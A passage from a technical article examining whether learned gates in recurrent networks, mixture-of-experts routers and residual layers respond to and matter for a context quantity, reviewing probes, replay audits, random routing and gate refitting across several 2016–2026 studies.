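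Iₜ = √Var( E[Xₜ₊₁ | history up to t] | history up to t − 1 )

The scale depends only on the history before the current value, so a gate could in principle follow it. Foo and Chang had earlier suggested that the forget gate, which controls how much of the old memory a recurrent network keeps, is roughly Iₜ/Iₜ₋₁. If so, any trained network would already provide the scale.

They trained two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the simpler GRU, to predict the next value of simulated series with a known scale. Each network had 32 units, and each unit had its own gate controlling how much it retained. One type of series came from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state influences each value, and another from an autoregression that switches between regimes. The table gives rank correlations with the scale and, for single units, the largest absolute correlation among the 32.

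| Series and network | Mean gate | Best single unit | Linear probe on all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov, LSTM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Hidden Markov, GRU | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Regime-switching, LSTM | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Regime-switching, GRU | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

The mean gate was nearly constant, and its correlation with the ratio Iₜ/Iₜ₋₁ was between −0.04 and 0.07 in every setting. The low correlation is good evidence against the proposed formula, but both results are weak evidence that the gates ignore the scale, because each gate acts on its own unit's memory and the network never uses their mean. Individual gates had standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.20, while the mean's was 0.01 to 0.04. The average of 32 unrelated gates, each with a standard deviation of 0.17, would have a standard deviation of 0.17/√32 = 0.03, so gates that vary independently would produce a nearly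 constant mean.

A mean is informative when most units move together. *Investigating gated recurrent neural networks for speech synthesis* (2016) averaged 256 forget gates and found that the mean peaked at the boundaries between speech sounds, which the network's input marked explicitly. In *The RNN Homunculus* (2026), the average update gate of a GRU that had learned a memory task was higher on uninformative tokens than on informative ones. A clear pattern in the mean is therefore evidence that the gate responds, but a flat mean is weak evidence that it doesn't.

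The single-unit results show that a network rarely has a gate unit dedicated to the scale. Only one of the four networks had a unit with a sizeable correlation. With about 50,000 data points, even the correlation of 0.03 was statistically significant, so only the sizes of the correlations are useful here.

The linear probe's results contradict the impression that the gate ignores the scale. Foo and Chang fitted the probe's 33 parameters (one weight per unit plus an offset) to about 27,000 points from half the test sequences and scored it on the other half, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. On the hidden Markov series, the probe ranked points in time by scale well, with rank correlations above 0.9, but it was less accurate about the scale's actual value, explaining only 47% and 57% of the variance.

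A probe can decode the scale from the 32 units together even though hardly any of them follows it. The units may instead follow which hidden state is likely, and the probe may combine their outputs to recover how uncertain the state is. In the hidden Markov series, the scale is large when the history leaves the state uncertain. Let s be the log-odds of one state, so that s = 0 means complete uncertainty. A gate σ(s − 2) rises as that state becomes likelier, and a gate σ(−s − 2) falls. Neither gate alone distinguishes certainty from uncertainty, but their sum is 0.24 at s = 0 and 0.88 at s = ±4, so a linear probe on the two gates could recover the uncertainty.

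The probe's success shows that the gates vary with the scale or with something closely related to it. That something is unlikely to be recent volatility, because simple moving averages of past squared revisions had correlations of only −0.03 to 0.14 on the same series. But the probe's score is weak evidence about whether training made the gates respond to the scale, because even random weights would pass on almost everything the hidden state encodes. Each network's gates take 33 numbers as input, the current value and the 32 numbers of the previous hidden state, so W has 32 rows and 33 columns and may lose only one direction.

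Foo and Chang report no random-gate control. They conclude that training a network to predict leads it to encode the scale, but that conclusion would also require a comparison with an untrained network, because untrained networks keep traces of recent values too.

The probe's weights also don't reliably show which units matter. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested ordinary least-squares probes, the kind that Foo and Chang used. The probes decoded their targets, but interventions along the probes' directions failed. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that mattered only to a true-or-false probe flipped 6% of a language model's outputs, while removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27%.

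### Parts of speech from the path of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts chosen at every layer together form a very wide gate output. Mixtral, for example, picks two of eight experts at each of 32 layers. That gives 28 possible pairs per layer and 28³² possible paths through the model, far more than there are words.

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, used such paths to predict which of 15 part-of-speech classes, such as noun or verb, a token belonged to. They recorded the paths of about 116,000 tokens from 5,000 English sentences in six models, and trained a small neural network on two-thirds of the tokens. Its accuracy on the rest ranged from 75% to 89% across models, and from 72% to 88% when it was given only the top-ranked expert at each layer.

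A baseline that always guessed a word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time, so a probe that only recognised the word from its path could match these results. Antoine and colleagues consider the path task harder because a path contains no explicit information about the word's form, and they take the scores as a sign that routers capture syntax. But a path can contain that information implicitly. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, found that a small neural network could identify most tokens in gpt-oss-20b using only the experts chosen for each one.

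The split between training and test data also favoured word recognition. Antoine and colleagues divided the data by token, so the same common words appeared in both sets, and two pieces of a single word, such as "human" and "ities", could be split between them. In three of the models, leaving out the first layers' experts hurt accuracy more than leaving out the last layers' experts. This is consistent with word recognition, since hidden states in the first layers mostly reflect the token's identity.

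Words with more than one part of speech would be a better test. If the path reflects only the word, a probe should not be able to tell "love" as a noun from "love" as a verb. The test would still need to control for the preceding word, as in the colon example.

In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen and colleagues held the output token fixed instead, comparing the experts a Qwen model used when producing its end-of-reply marker. Fewer than 5% of nearest neighbours came from a different problem. But as in their comparison of reasoning effort, the token the router read could still differ between problems.

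### A gate's size and what the model needs

A gate's average size may not measure how much the model needs the signal it controls. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, tested whether it does on a network that estimates four physiological parameters from simulated recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The network receives seven summary statistics from each of five electrodes, and a gate multiplies each statistic by a weight between 0 and 1.

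They scored each statistic by its gate weight times its standardised size, averaged over inputs. For comparison, they removed each statistic in turn, retrained the network from scratch, and measured the fall in R², the share of variation in the true parameters that the estimates explain. They averaged the results over nine training runs.

| Statistic | Fall in R² when removed | Gate score (sigmoid) |
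|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 |

The two rankings were negatively correlated, at −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for a softmax version whose seven weights sum to 1. The correlation was weaker with the gate weights alone (−0.30 and −0.21), so part of the disagreement came from multiplying the weights by the size of the statistic.

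Removing a statistic is an imperfect benchmark because it measures only what the other six statistics cannot replace. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both reflect how fast the signal oscillates, so a network might rely on both and lose little when either is missing. But overlap cannot explain the result for signal power. R² fell from 0.79 to about 0.58 without signal power, and the network with the sigmoid gate reached 0.79, so it must have relied heavily on signal power even though signal power had the lowest gate score of the seven statistics.

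Later layers can compensate for a small gate. A gate of 0.2 followed by a weight of 5 has the same effect as a gate of 0.8 followed by a weight of 1.25, since both multiply the signal by 1. A gate's average level is therefore partly arbitrary. A fixed later weight cannot cancel changes in the gate from one input to the next, so those changes are better evidence of what the gate does.

Routing weights are also a poor guide to which experts matter. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of a token's chosen experts, one at a time, and compared the increases in loss. They tested five layers in each of three models, using 200 token positions per test. Rankings based on overall statistics, such as how often the router used an expert or its average weight when chosen, never reliably predicted which removal would increase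 loss more. Rankings based on the expert's weight for that token did so in only one of the 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect was small (d = 0.23).

The tests were too imprecise to rule out small effects elsewhere. In much of OLMoE, removing experts also did little harm, which left little to predict. At the tested layers among the first ten, removing seven of a token's eight chosen experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. A router could therefore give an expert much more weight when C is true and have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

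## Whether the model depends on how the gate varies

Testing for an idle gate, whose values vary without affecting the model's output, requires a different experiment from testing for a blind gate. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* distinguishes three properties. The first is whether the gate's values vary, and the second is whether the trained model's output depends on which input and token receives each value. The third is conditional execution, which should result in fewer operations or a shorter running time.

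These properties don't always occur together. A residual gate multiplies a block's output by g, so the model computes the whole block even when g is 0.01. A top-k router skips some experts but always runs k of them, so its choice of experts doesn't necessarily change the amount of computation. Heatmaps and variance splits measure only variation. Measuring functional dependence requires changing the gate's values in a trained model and recording how the loss changes.

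### Recording the gate and replaying it

The same paper introduces a procedure for this, the Frozen-Controller Audit ("controller" is its word for a gate). It has three steps:

1. Run the unmodified model on each test input and record every gate value at every layer and token.
2. Switch the gate off, feed the recorded values back in, and check that the model's outputs are exactly the same as before.
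3. Replay altered values, with all the model's weights unchanged, and record the rise in loss.

The check in step 2 catches mistakes such as feeding a value to the wrong layer. If the outputs differ, any later rise in loss could come from the replay itself.

Recording the values first matters because gates in later layers react to changes in earlier ones. Suppose two layers together should add 1 to some coordinate, and the second layer's gate makes up whatever the first doesn't add. For one input, the gates are 0.7 and 0.3. If a researcher replaces the first with 0.2 and lets the second respond, the second rises to 0.8 and the total is still 1. The loss doesn't change, even though the model depended on the first gate's value. If the second gate is held at its recorded 0.3, the total falls to 0.5 and the dependence becomes visible. Letting later gates respond can also exaggerate the damage,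 because a disturbed hidden state may push them to values they would never normally take.

The audit alters the recorded values in several ways. It gives each input the values from another input, keeping each value at its position, and it shuffles the values among the tokens of one input. It also replaces them with averages estimated on separate text, using either one average for each layer and position or one for each layer. As a reference point, it removes the differences between layers or, in a model that mixes the outputs of several layers, the differences in how it weights them.

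Swapping and shuffling can do overlapping damage, so the audit also applies both at once. Let L₀ be the normal loss, L_I the loss after swapping inputs, L_T the loss after shuffling tokens, and L_IT the loss after both. Then

input effect = ½[(L_I − L₀) + (L_IT − L_T)]

token effect = ½[(L_T − L₀) + (L_IT − L_I)]

interaction = L_IT − L_I − L_T + L₀

For a fixed profile S and a reference R with the structure removed, the retention is

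retention = 1 − (L_S − L₀)/(L_R − L₀)

A retention of 100% means the fixed profile performs as well as the original gate, and 0% means it does no better than the reference.

### A gate that a fixed profile can replace

FeatureGate is a residual gate that produces one value for each layer and token. The audit covered seven 24-layer models with 76 million parameters and three 40-layer models with 504 million, each trained from a different random seed. The researchers decided in advance to call the effect of a fixed layer profile small if the 95% confidence interval for the rise in loss lay entirely below 0.002 nats, and to call retention high if its confidence interval lay entirely above 95%.

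The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, for the smaller FeatureGate models and for MUDDPythia-1.4B, a public model with a different kind of gate.

| Replayed values | FeatureGate, 76M | MUDDPythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Another input's values | 0.00095 | 1.91 |
| Shuffled among tokens | 0.00191 | 2.96 |
| Average for each layer and position | 0.00056 | 1.02 |
| Average for each layer | 0.00129 | 1.98 |
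| Layer structure removed | 0.098 | 7.42 |

Using a single fixed value for each layer met the threshold for a small effect and retained 98.70% of the gap. In the larger models, it raised the loss by 0.00118 and retained 99.43%. FeatureGate evidently depends on how strongly each layer contributes, but hardly at all on which input or token receives which value. Using a separate average for each position within each layer removed more than half of the small increase in loss, so part of what looks like a response to the text is a fixed pattern along the sequence.

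Consistent with this, the layer alone explained 87 to 96% of the gate's variance. On WikiText-103, 76M models trained with one learned constant per layer also did about as well as those with FeatureGate, with perplexities per byte of 3.084 and 3.086 respectively. At 504M, FeatureGate's perplexity per byte was lower by less than 0.004.

The gates still vary, and every alteration raised the loss in all seven of the smaller models. The variation makes little difference to the average loss, but this does not show that the gate is constant or independent of any particular C.

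### A model that needs each value in its place

The audit found much larger effects in MUDDPythia than in FeatureGate, which is evidence that it can detect dependence and that FeatureGate's small effects weren't due to an insensitive test. MUDDPythia's gates decide how much of each earlier layer's output goes into the queries, keys, values and residual stream of a later layer. Exact replay reproduced its normal loss of 2.87, but giving each input another input's gate values raised the loss to 4.77, and shuffling them among tokens raised it to 5.83. The two models' losses aren't quite comparable, because FeatureGate predicts single bytes and MUDDPythia predicts longer tokens, but this explains only a small part of the thousandfold difference in effects.

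Swapping and shuffling together raised MUDDPythia's loss by 3.01, only 0.04 more than shuffling alone. Swapping alone raised it by 1.91, so the input effect is ½(1.91 + 0.04) = 0.97. The token effect is 2.03 and the interaction is −1.86. Under both alterations, a token receives gate values that the model computed for different content, so it would be wrong to read the two effects as separate mechanisms.

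Swapping also moves a gate further from its original value than averaging does. If the rise in loss is proportional to the squared change in the gate, replacing a value with the mean raises the loss in proportion to the variance, and replacing it with an independent draw raises it twice as much. The measured ratios between swapping inputs and averaging by layer and position are close to this, at 1.7 for FeatureGate and 1.9 for MUDDPythia, so the larger rise in loss from swapping needs no further explanation.

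Retention can be misleading without the underlying losses. MUDDPythia's fixed profile retained 73% of its gap, and the profile that also kept position retained 86%, but even the latter raised the loss by 1.02 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 2.8. The percentages are high only because the reference raised the loss much more. Similarly, FeatureGate's retention was higher at 504M than at 76M mainly because removing the layer structure raised the loss twice as much in the larger models, while the increase from the fixed profile hardly changed.

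Neither model saves computation. Both run every block, and FeatureGate took 25.3 milliseconds per batch, compared with 19.4 for the same network without gates.

Replacing a varying signal with its average has a precedent in research on attention. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention weights of several pretrained transformers with their averages over many inputs. Performance on six tasks fell by an average of only 8% relative to the baseline, and replacing half of the attention matrices reduced it little or not at all. The better models lost more performance, so FeatureGate's result may not hold for much stronger models.

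### Dependence after training is not the same as need

A large penalty shows that the trained network relies on its gate, but not that the task requires the gate to vary, because the rest of the network has adapted to the values the gate normally produces.

In *Architecture—Optimization Co-Design for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Niu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks depend on how their gates vary. The networks learn to solve an equation by reducing how far their output violates it. Each layer encodes the input coordinates in two ways, and a gate blends the two encodings. After training, the researchers made the gates uniform, averaged them over inputs, permuted them across inputs, or exchanged the weights of the two encodings. Each change increased the error in all five runs on each of three equations. The error rose roughly a hundredfold to a thousandfold for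 the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid flow, and tenfold to a hundredfold for the other two.

They also trained networks from scratch with gates that could not vary with the input. These networks' errors were only 2.8, 1.3 and 4.3 times those of the full design. Even these ratios may overstate the value of a varying gate, because the full design had about six times as many parameters as the fixed-gate networks. An ungated network of the same size as the full design had errors 2.4, 1.2 and 1.2 times those of the full design. Replaying altered gate values tests whether a trained model relies on its gate, but deciding whether to build a varying gate requires comparing separately trained models.

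### Random routing

For routers, a simple test related to the audit is to choose experts at random. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in one layer at a time, in the deeper half of three models, and averaged the accuracy over five multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 67.9% to 66.3% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 54.2% to 53.0% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 73.0% to 72.1% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since guessing would score about 35%, the models lost roughly 3 to 6% of their advantage over guessing.

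Random routing is a harsher test than swapping choices between inputs, because it also ignores which experts the layer normally uses most. A small penalty is therefore fairly good evidence that the model does not depend much on that layer's choices. But the result applies to one layer at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 24 layers in its deeper half, and the others may compensate when one is routed at random.

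The penalty also depends on whether the layer has shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained matched models of about 500 million parameters with and without shared experts. Random routing in the early and middle layers raised perplexity much less in the model with shared experts, because those experts supplied most of the layer's output. A router in such a layer could respond strongly to C and still have little effect on the layer's output. Shared experts can't fully explain Huang and colleagues' results, though, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has none and lost the least accuracy.

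### When the experts change but the output may not

A change in the router's selection is not yet a change in the model's output. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, gave each router a second input, a state of 128 numbers that each layer updates and the experts never read. The router's scores are

r = W_h h + W_s s

where s is that state. Each router picks 2 of 16 experts. Deleting the term W_s s, while leaving h and s as they were, changed the selected pair in 87.6% of decisions in models built from SmolLM2 and 69.9% in models built from Gemma, averaged over three training runs each.

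These figures show that the routers respond strongly to the second term, but not how much the model's predictions depend on it, because Javat and Kazakov recalculated only the one router and did not pass the new selection on to later layers. In a separate experiment, they removed a single earlier update to the state and let the rest of the model run. The next-token probabilities shifted by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of just 0.0016 nats in the SmolLM2 models and 0.0162 in the Gemma models. One update is much less than the whole state, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but only the second measures an effect on output.

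Deleting W_s s removes its average as well as its variation between tokens. If the term were identical for every token, it would act as a fixed preference for certain experts, and deleting it would still change many selections. Replacing s with its average, or with the state from another token, would show how much of the 87.6% depends on the information s carries about each token. Ordinary models without the state had almost the same perplexity (within 0.2% on average), so here too the trained routers rely on the state even though the task doesn't seem to require it.

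### Statistics in place of interventions

Routing statistics may not show whether the model depends on how the gate varies, so the intervention is still needed. Engmann and colleagues found that overall statistics did not reliably predict the damage from removing an expert. They tested four statistics, including the size and variability of an expert's output, and every standardised effect was below 0.23 across the 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

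The weight that the router gave an expert for the token in question did slightly better, but the contrast is weaker than it appears. For the four statistics, Engmann and colleagues required both a t-test and a rank-based test to pass a corrected threshold. They rejected an effect of 0.222 for the variability of outputs in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer because its rank-based p-value was 0.036. Their only positive result for the per-token weight was an effect of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer. Its rank-based p-value was 0.019 against a corrected threshold of 0.01, so it would fail the same rule. It is safer to conclude that neither overall statistics nor per-token weights can dependably replace an intervention in these models.

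Forcing a router to make an unusual choice isn't a good substitute either, because it tests whether routing can control the output, not whether the model depends on the router's usual choices. Athmaram and colleagues routed a colon in Python code to the experts normally used for clock times, and the share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%. When they instead removed one expert that the router had chosen by itself for a religious or clock-time prompt, they found no reliable drop beyond what removing a comparable expert caused. This second experiment does test for dependence, but removing a single expert may be too small a change to reveal it.

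### From all variation to a named quantity

The Frozen-Controller Audit tests whether the model depends on any of the gate's variation with input or position, but it doesn't identify what the gate responds to. For example, MUDDPythia's large penalties could come entirely from the gate's response to a token's identity, not to its relevance to a question.

FeatureGate's small penalties are also limited evidence about other gates, because its gate reads only four summary statistics: the entropy of the attention weights, how much attention differs between adjacent layers, a normalised log-partition value (the logarithm of a softmax's denominator), and the relative size of the block's update. A context quantity can affect the gate only by changing one of these. A gate that reads the whole hidden state might learn to do much more.

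Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide dependence on a rare C. If the wrong gate value raises the loss by 0.2 nats on only one token in 150, the average rises by just 0.0013, about the same as the increase from FeatureGate's fixed layer profile. Engmann and colleagues found that damage can be very uneven. When they removed seven of a token's eight experts from OLMoE's last layer, the loss rose by an average of 0.43 nats, but the median rise was below 0.02, and the rise was at least 2.6 on the worst-affected 5% of tokens.

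A researcher can adapt the audit to a named C by swapping gate values only between inputs that match in everything else. This is an extension of the published method. For each input x, it needs two donors. One, x′, differs from x in C. The other, x″, has the same C but differs from x about as much in its wording. Writing L(x, g) for the loss on x with replayed gate values g,

D_C = mean[ L(x, g(x′)) − L(x, g(x″)) ]

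The second donor is necessary because gate values from any other prompt may do some harm.

In the matched phonebook prompts described earlier, x could be a request for Alice's number, x′ a request for Bob's, and x″ a rewording of x with the same length. The researcher would replace the gate values only at Alice's entry and measure the loss on the digits of her number in the answer. Suppose the loss is 0.50 with the original values, 0.53 with those from x″ and 0.62 with those from x′. Using another prompt's values at all raises the loss by 0.03, and using values that the gate produced when the entry was irrelevant raises it by a further 0.09, which is D_C.

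Interpreting D_C requires a constancy test. If the gate ignores C, both donors supply nearly the same values and D_C will usually be close to zero. If the gate clearly changes with C but D_C is still close to zero, the model isn't using that change on these inputs. A negative D_C means that the values from the wrong context work better, so the gate responds to C in an unhelpful direction. The gate patching in Mamba exchanged values in a similar way, but its prompts differed in a flag rather than in which entry was relevant.

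Ordinary text can replace written pairs if there is enough of it. The researcher would group tokens by everything that should stay fixed, then compare swaps between tokens that differ in C with swaps between tokens that don't. Random swaps work poorly when C is rare. If C is true for one token in 150, only about 1.3% of random swaps pair a token where C is true with one where it is false, so the researcher should choose those swaps deliberately and report the loss separately for tokens where C is true. For a router, it also helps to replay the selection and the weights separately, since the model may depend on C through only one of them.

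## Refitting the gate to see whether it could use the quantity

A constancy test may suggest that a gate ignores C, but it doesn't show why. Using C might not lower the loss. The gate's form might be unable to use C, as when a linear gate would need to detect whether two signs match. Or a gate of the same form might be able to use C, but training didn't find the right weights. To help separate these cases, the researcher freezes the rest of the model, retrains the gate with and without C supplied, and compares the loss on held-out text.

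### Setting up the refit

Statisticians use the same comparison to measure a variable's importance. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) calls it leave-one-covariate-out, which means dropping one input, refitting the model, and measuring the rise in prediction error. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes a similar comparison with hidden states by fitting one probe to a baseline plus the representation and another to the baseline plus zeros.

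For a gate with input x and a yes-or-no C, a good way to supply C is to give the gate separate weights for each value:

g = σ(w_C·x + b_C)

Adding only a term uC to the score would miss a case like σ(2tc), where C raises the gate for some tokens and lowers it for others.

Withholding C takes more care, because x may already encode it. A refit on x alone could then do as well as one given C, even if C was very useful. The version without C should therefore use x with C erased, for example with LEACE. It should also get shuffled C labels in place of the real ones, so that both versions have the same number of weights. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses the name permute-and-relearn for refitting on shuffled values. In its simulation, permute-and-relearn ranked variables in the same order as dropping them did.

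Two more refits use x unchanged and no labels, one with the original form of gate and one with a more flexible form, such as a small neural network. Suppose the original gate gives a held-out loss of 2.50. The refits might then give any of these patterns:

| C withheld | x unchanged | x unchanged, flexible gate | C supplied | Likely reason for ignoring C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 | C would not help this model |
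| 2.49 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.46 | Training did not find the weights |
| 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.46 | 2.46 | The gate's form cannot use C |
| 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.46 | C is missing from the gate's input |

The refit with C lowers the loss by 0.04, but the refit without C also lowers it by 0.01, perhaps because of the extra training, so C accounts for only 0.03. The flexible gate may also improve by using something other than C, so it too has to be refitted without C for comparison. Every refit has to train to convergence. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leave-one-covariate-out recovers a variable's true contribution if both fitted models approach the best possible predictor.

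A lower loss after refitting the gate with C supplied shows that C was usable, but not that the original gate ignored it. Suppose the original gate is 0.30 when C is false and 0.36 when it is true, while the values that minimize the loss are 0.20 and 0.80. Refitting would lower the loss even though the original gate already responded to C. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) makes the more general point that comparing two fitted models doesn't measure how much either one relies on the variable. Evidence that the original gate ignores C still has to come from testing whether that gate's value stays constant when C changes.

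Yarden and colleagues supplied C to Mamba's gates crudely, by scaling them with an oracle. Refitting the gates on their own inputs would test whether they could respond to relevance without the oracle.

### Token and context gates in GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted new gates to frozen models to find out what information a gate needs. Each gate chooses whether to use a layer's MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately, or a linear approximation that takes less compute. For each token, Balogh measured how much the loss rose when the approximation replaced the MLP, then trained a logistic gate to predict whether that increase was above or below the median.

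In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh used 50,000 tokens to fit this gate to three inputs: the MLP's full input x, the token part e (the token's embedding and position), and the context part c = x − e. The table gives each gate's AUC, along with a column that Balogh labels "Token Type" but does not define.

| Layer | Full input | Token part | Context part | Token type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
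| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

Balogh concludes that context alone is sufficient and that token identity "adds nothing". The table doesn't support the second claim. The token part alone achieves 92% of the full gate's advantage over chance (0.5) at layer 1, 86% at layer 12 and 61% at layer 23. The score in the token-type column is higher than the full gate's at layer 1, equal to it at layer 12 and only 0.002 lower at layer 23. If token type means a category such as function word or punctuation, then a simple property of the token predicts the cost about as well as the whole hidden state does.

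The AUCs have no error bars. Even if all 50,000 tokens were test data, an AUC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.003, so most of the gaps at layer 1 could be noise. The gap of 0.042 between the full input and the token part at layer 23 is much too large to be noise, so context probably does add something there.

The context part c also contains information about the token, because earlier layers computed x partly from the token and subtracting e puts a negative copy of the embedding into c. If x were perpendicular to e, the subtraction alone would produce a cosine of −‖e‖/‖c‖ between e and c. With the lengths Balogh gives, that is −3.1/6.3 = −0.49 at layer 1 and −3.1/9.7 = −0.32 at layer 23. Balogh reports a cosine of about −0.35 and suggests that context overwrites the token's identity, but a negative cosine of this size is not evidence of overwriting.

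The comparison also can't measure what the token adds to context, because a linear gate on x = e + c must apply the same weights to e and c. This is why the context gate can beat the full gate at layer 1. A better test would compare a gate that takes only c as input with one that takes c and e as separate inputs.

Balogh has other evidence against routing by token. At layer 12, 221 tokens had an average cost above 0.05, but their costs had almost no correlation with the same tokens' costs in other Wikipedia articles (0.041) or in fiction (−0.062). This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of tokens. However, some averages came from as few as ten occurrences, and selecting only tokens with high averages favours those whose averages were high by chance, so the correlation across all tokens may be larger.

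The labels make every gate look weak because they split tokens at the median increase in loss. At layer 12, the approximation raises the loss by 0.003 at the median and 0.45 at the 95th percentile, so many tokens near the median have different labels but almost identical increases in loss. AUC counts a mistake on one of these tokens as heavily as a mistake that raises the loss by 0.45. The gates were more useful than their AUCs suggest, since they sent 25 to 56% of tokens through the approximation while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Refitted gates are therefore better compared by loss than by classification score.

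### Experts the router did not try

A router may fail to use C because it was never trained on what other experts would have done. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested whether better selections of experts were available in Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE. They took each model's own correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they kept the model fixed and compared the router's selection in one layer with 32 alternatives of the same size, sampled by adding noise to the router's scores. They scored each selection by the probability the model gave to the next token of the solution when using it.

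They grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternatives. In the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 78.7% of tokens were "confident" (average above 0.9), and the choice of experts hardly mattered. Another 6.9% were "fragile" (average of 0.5 or less). For these, the router's selection was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time and gave the next token an average probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best selection. In the other three models, the gap for fragile tokens ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 percentage points.

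These figures overstate how badly the router does. The best selection is chosen after seeing the right answer, which no router can do. The alternatives are also noisy versions of the router's own choice, so some will beat it by luck and it will rarely come first. The router's selection was among the top ten for 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30.3% expected from a random ranking. On these tokens the router is close to uninformative, but it isn't systematically choosing bad experts.

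Yoon and colleagues attribute the problem to how routers learn. Let y be the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, Eⱼ(x) the output of expert j and gⱼ its weight. The gradient of the loss L with respect to expert j's score is

∂L/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇L·(Eⱼ(x) − y) if the router selected expert j, and 0 otherwise

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to y. Suppose the router selects experts 1 and 2 with equal weights, and the loss would fall if y moved towards expert 1's output. The update raises expert 1's score and lowers expert 2's by the same amount. It says nothing about expert 3, which never ran and might have been better than both. Load balancing can make the router use expert 3 more often overall, but it carries no information about which tokens expert 3 would help.

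The router can still learn, because tokens share its weights. Expert 3 may run on similar tokens, and expert 2's score may eventually fall below expert 3's. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes exploration of alternative selections as limited rather than absent. Some newer training methods still have this limitation. *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) uses each token's loss to sharpen or flatten the weights of the selected experts. This improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the loss still comes only from experts that ran.

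To test whether the router could do better, Yoon and colleagues refitted only the final layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, changing about 0.001% of the parameters. They used just over 2,000 correct solutions for each model. Wherever the loss on a token exceeded 0.1, they sampled alternative selections of experts. If the best one beat the router's choice, they trained the router to prefer it.

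Yoon and colleagues evaluated the updated models on 60 problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 and 30 from HMMT 2025, generating 160 answers per problem. They measured pass@K, the probability that at least one of K answers is correct. Both models scored slightly higher with the updated router than with the original for most values of K on both benchmarks. They show the gains only as curves, call them small, and treat them as a minimal check that improvement is possible.

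The confidence bands reflect the randomness of the answers but not the choice of problems, so they don't show that the gain would carry over to other problems. The experiment also lacks a router refitted on the same solutions without the comparisons between selections. Such a router might have improved too, just from the extra training on mathematics. On the original model's solutions, the updated router's selection was the best for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability of the next token across all groups, calculated from the paper's figures, rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%.

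### A memory gate that favours frequent phrases

Lin proposes that training can also go wrong when a gate learns a preference early and keeps it after it stops being useful. Lin added Engram-style memory to a GPT-2-style model with 185 million parameters, or 314 million including the memory, and trained it for 5,000 steps on about 82 million tokens. The two main versions were each trained with three random seeds. One used ordinary hashed tables, where different phrases can share a row. The other, Engram-Nine, gave a separate row to each of the 100,000 most frequent two-token phrases and to as many three-token phrases.

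Early in training, the loss was lower after frequent phrases than after rare ones. This reversed between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and by the end the loss was 0.07 to 0.17 higher after frequent phrases. The average gate fell from about 1.0 to about 0.65 over training but stayed higher for frequent phrases than for rare ones. In a model with hashed tables, positions with gates from 0.2 to 0.4 had an average loss of 3.90, and 34% of them followed frequent phrases. Positions with gates above 0.8 had an average loss of 5.28, and 76% of them followed frequent phrases.

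The gate has no explicit input for phrase frequency, and Lin suggests adding one. But the gate's average value already differs between frequent and rare phrases, so the hidden state or the retrieved vector must contain something correlated with frequency. The retrieved vector might, since training updates a frequent phrase's row far more often. An explicit input might still help.

It is also unclear whether the preference is a mistake. A gate should open where the memory lowers the loss, even if the loss there remains high. Suppose the memory cuts the loss from 5.6 to 5.3 at one position and from 3.91 to 3.90 at another. The gate should open more at the first, even though the loss there is higher. Balogh's method avoids this problem by measuring the loss both ways at each token. Lin didn't measure the memory's benefit this way or refit the gate with frequency as an input, so the results don't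 show that a different gate would do better.

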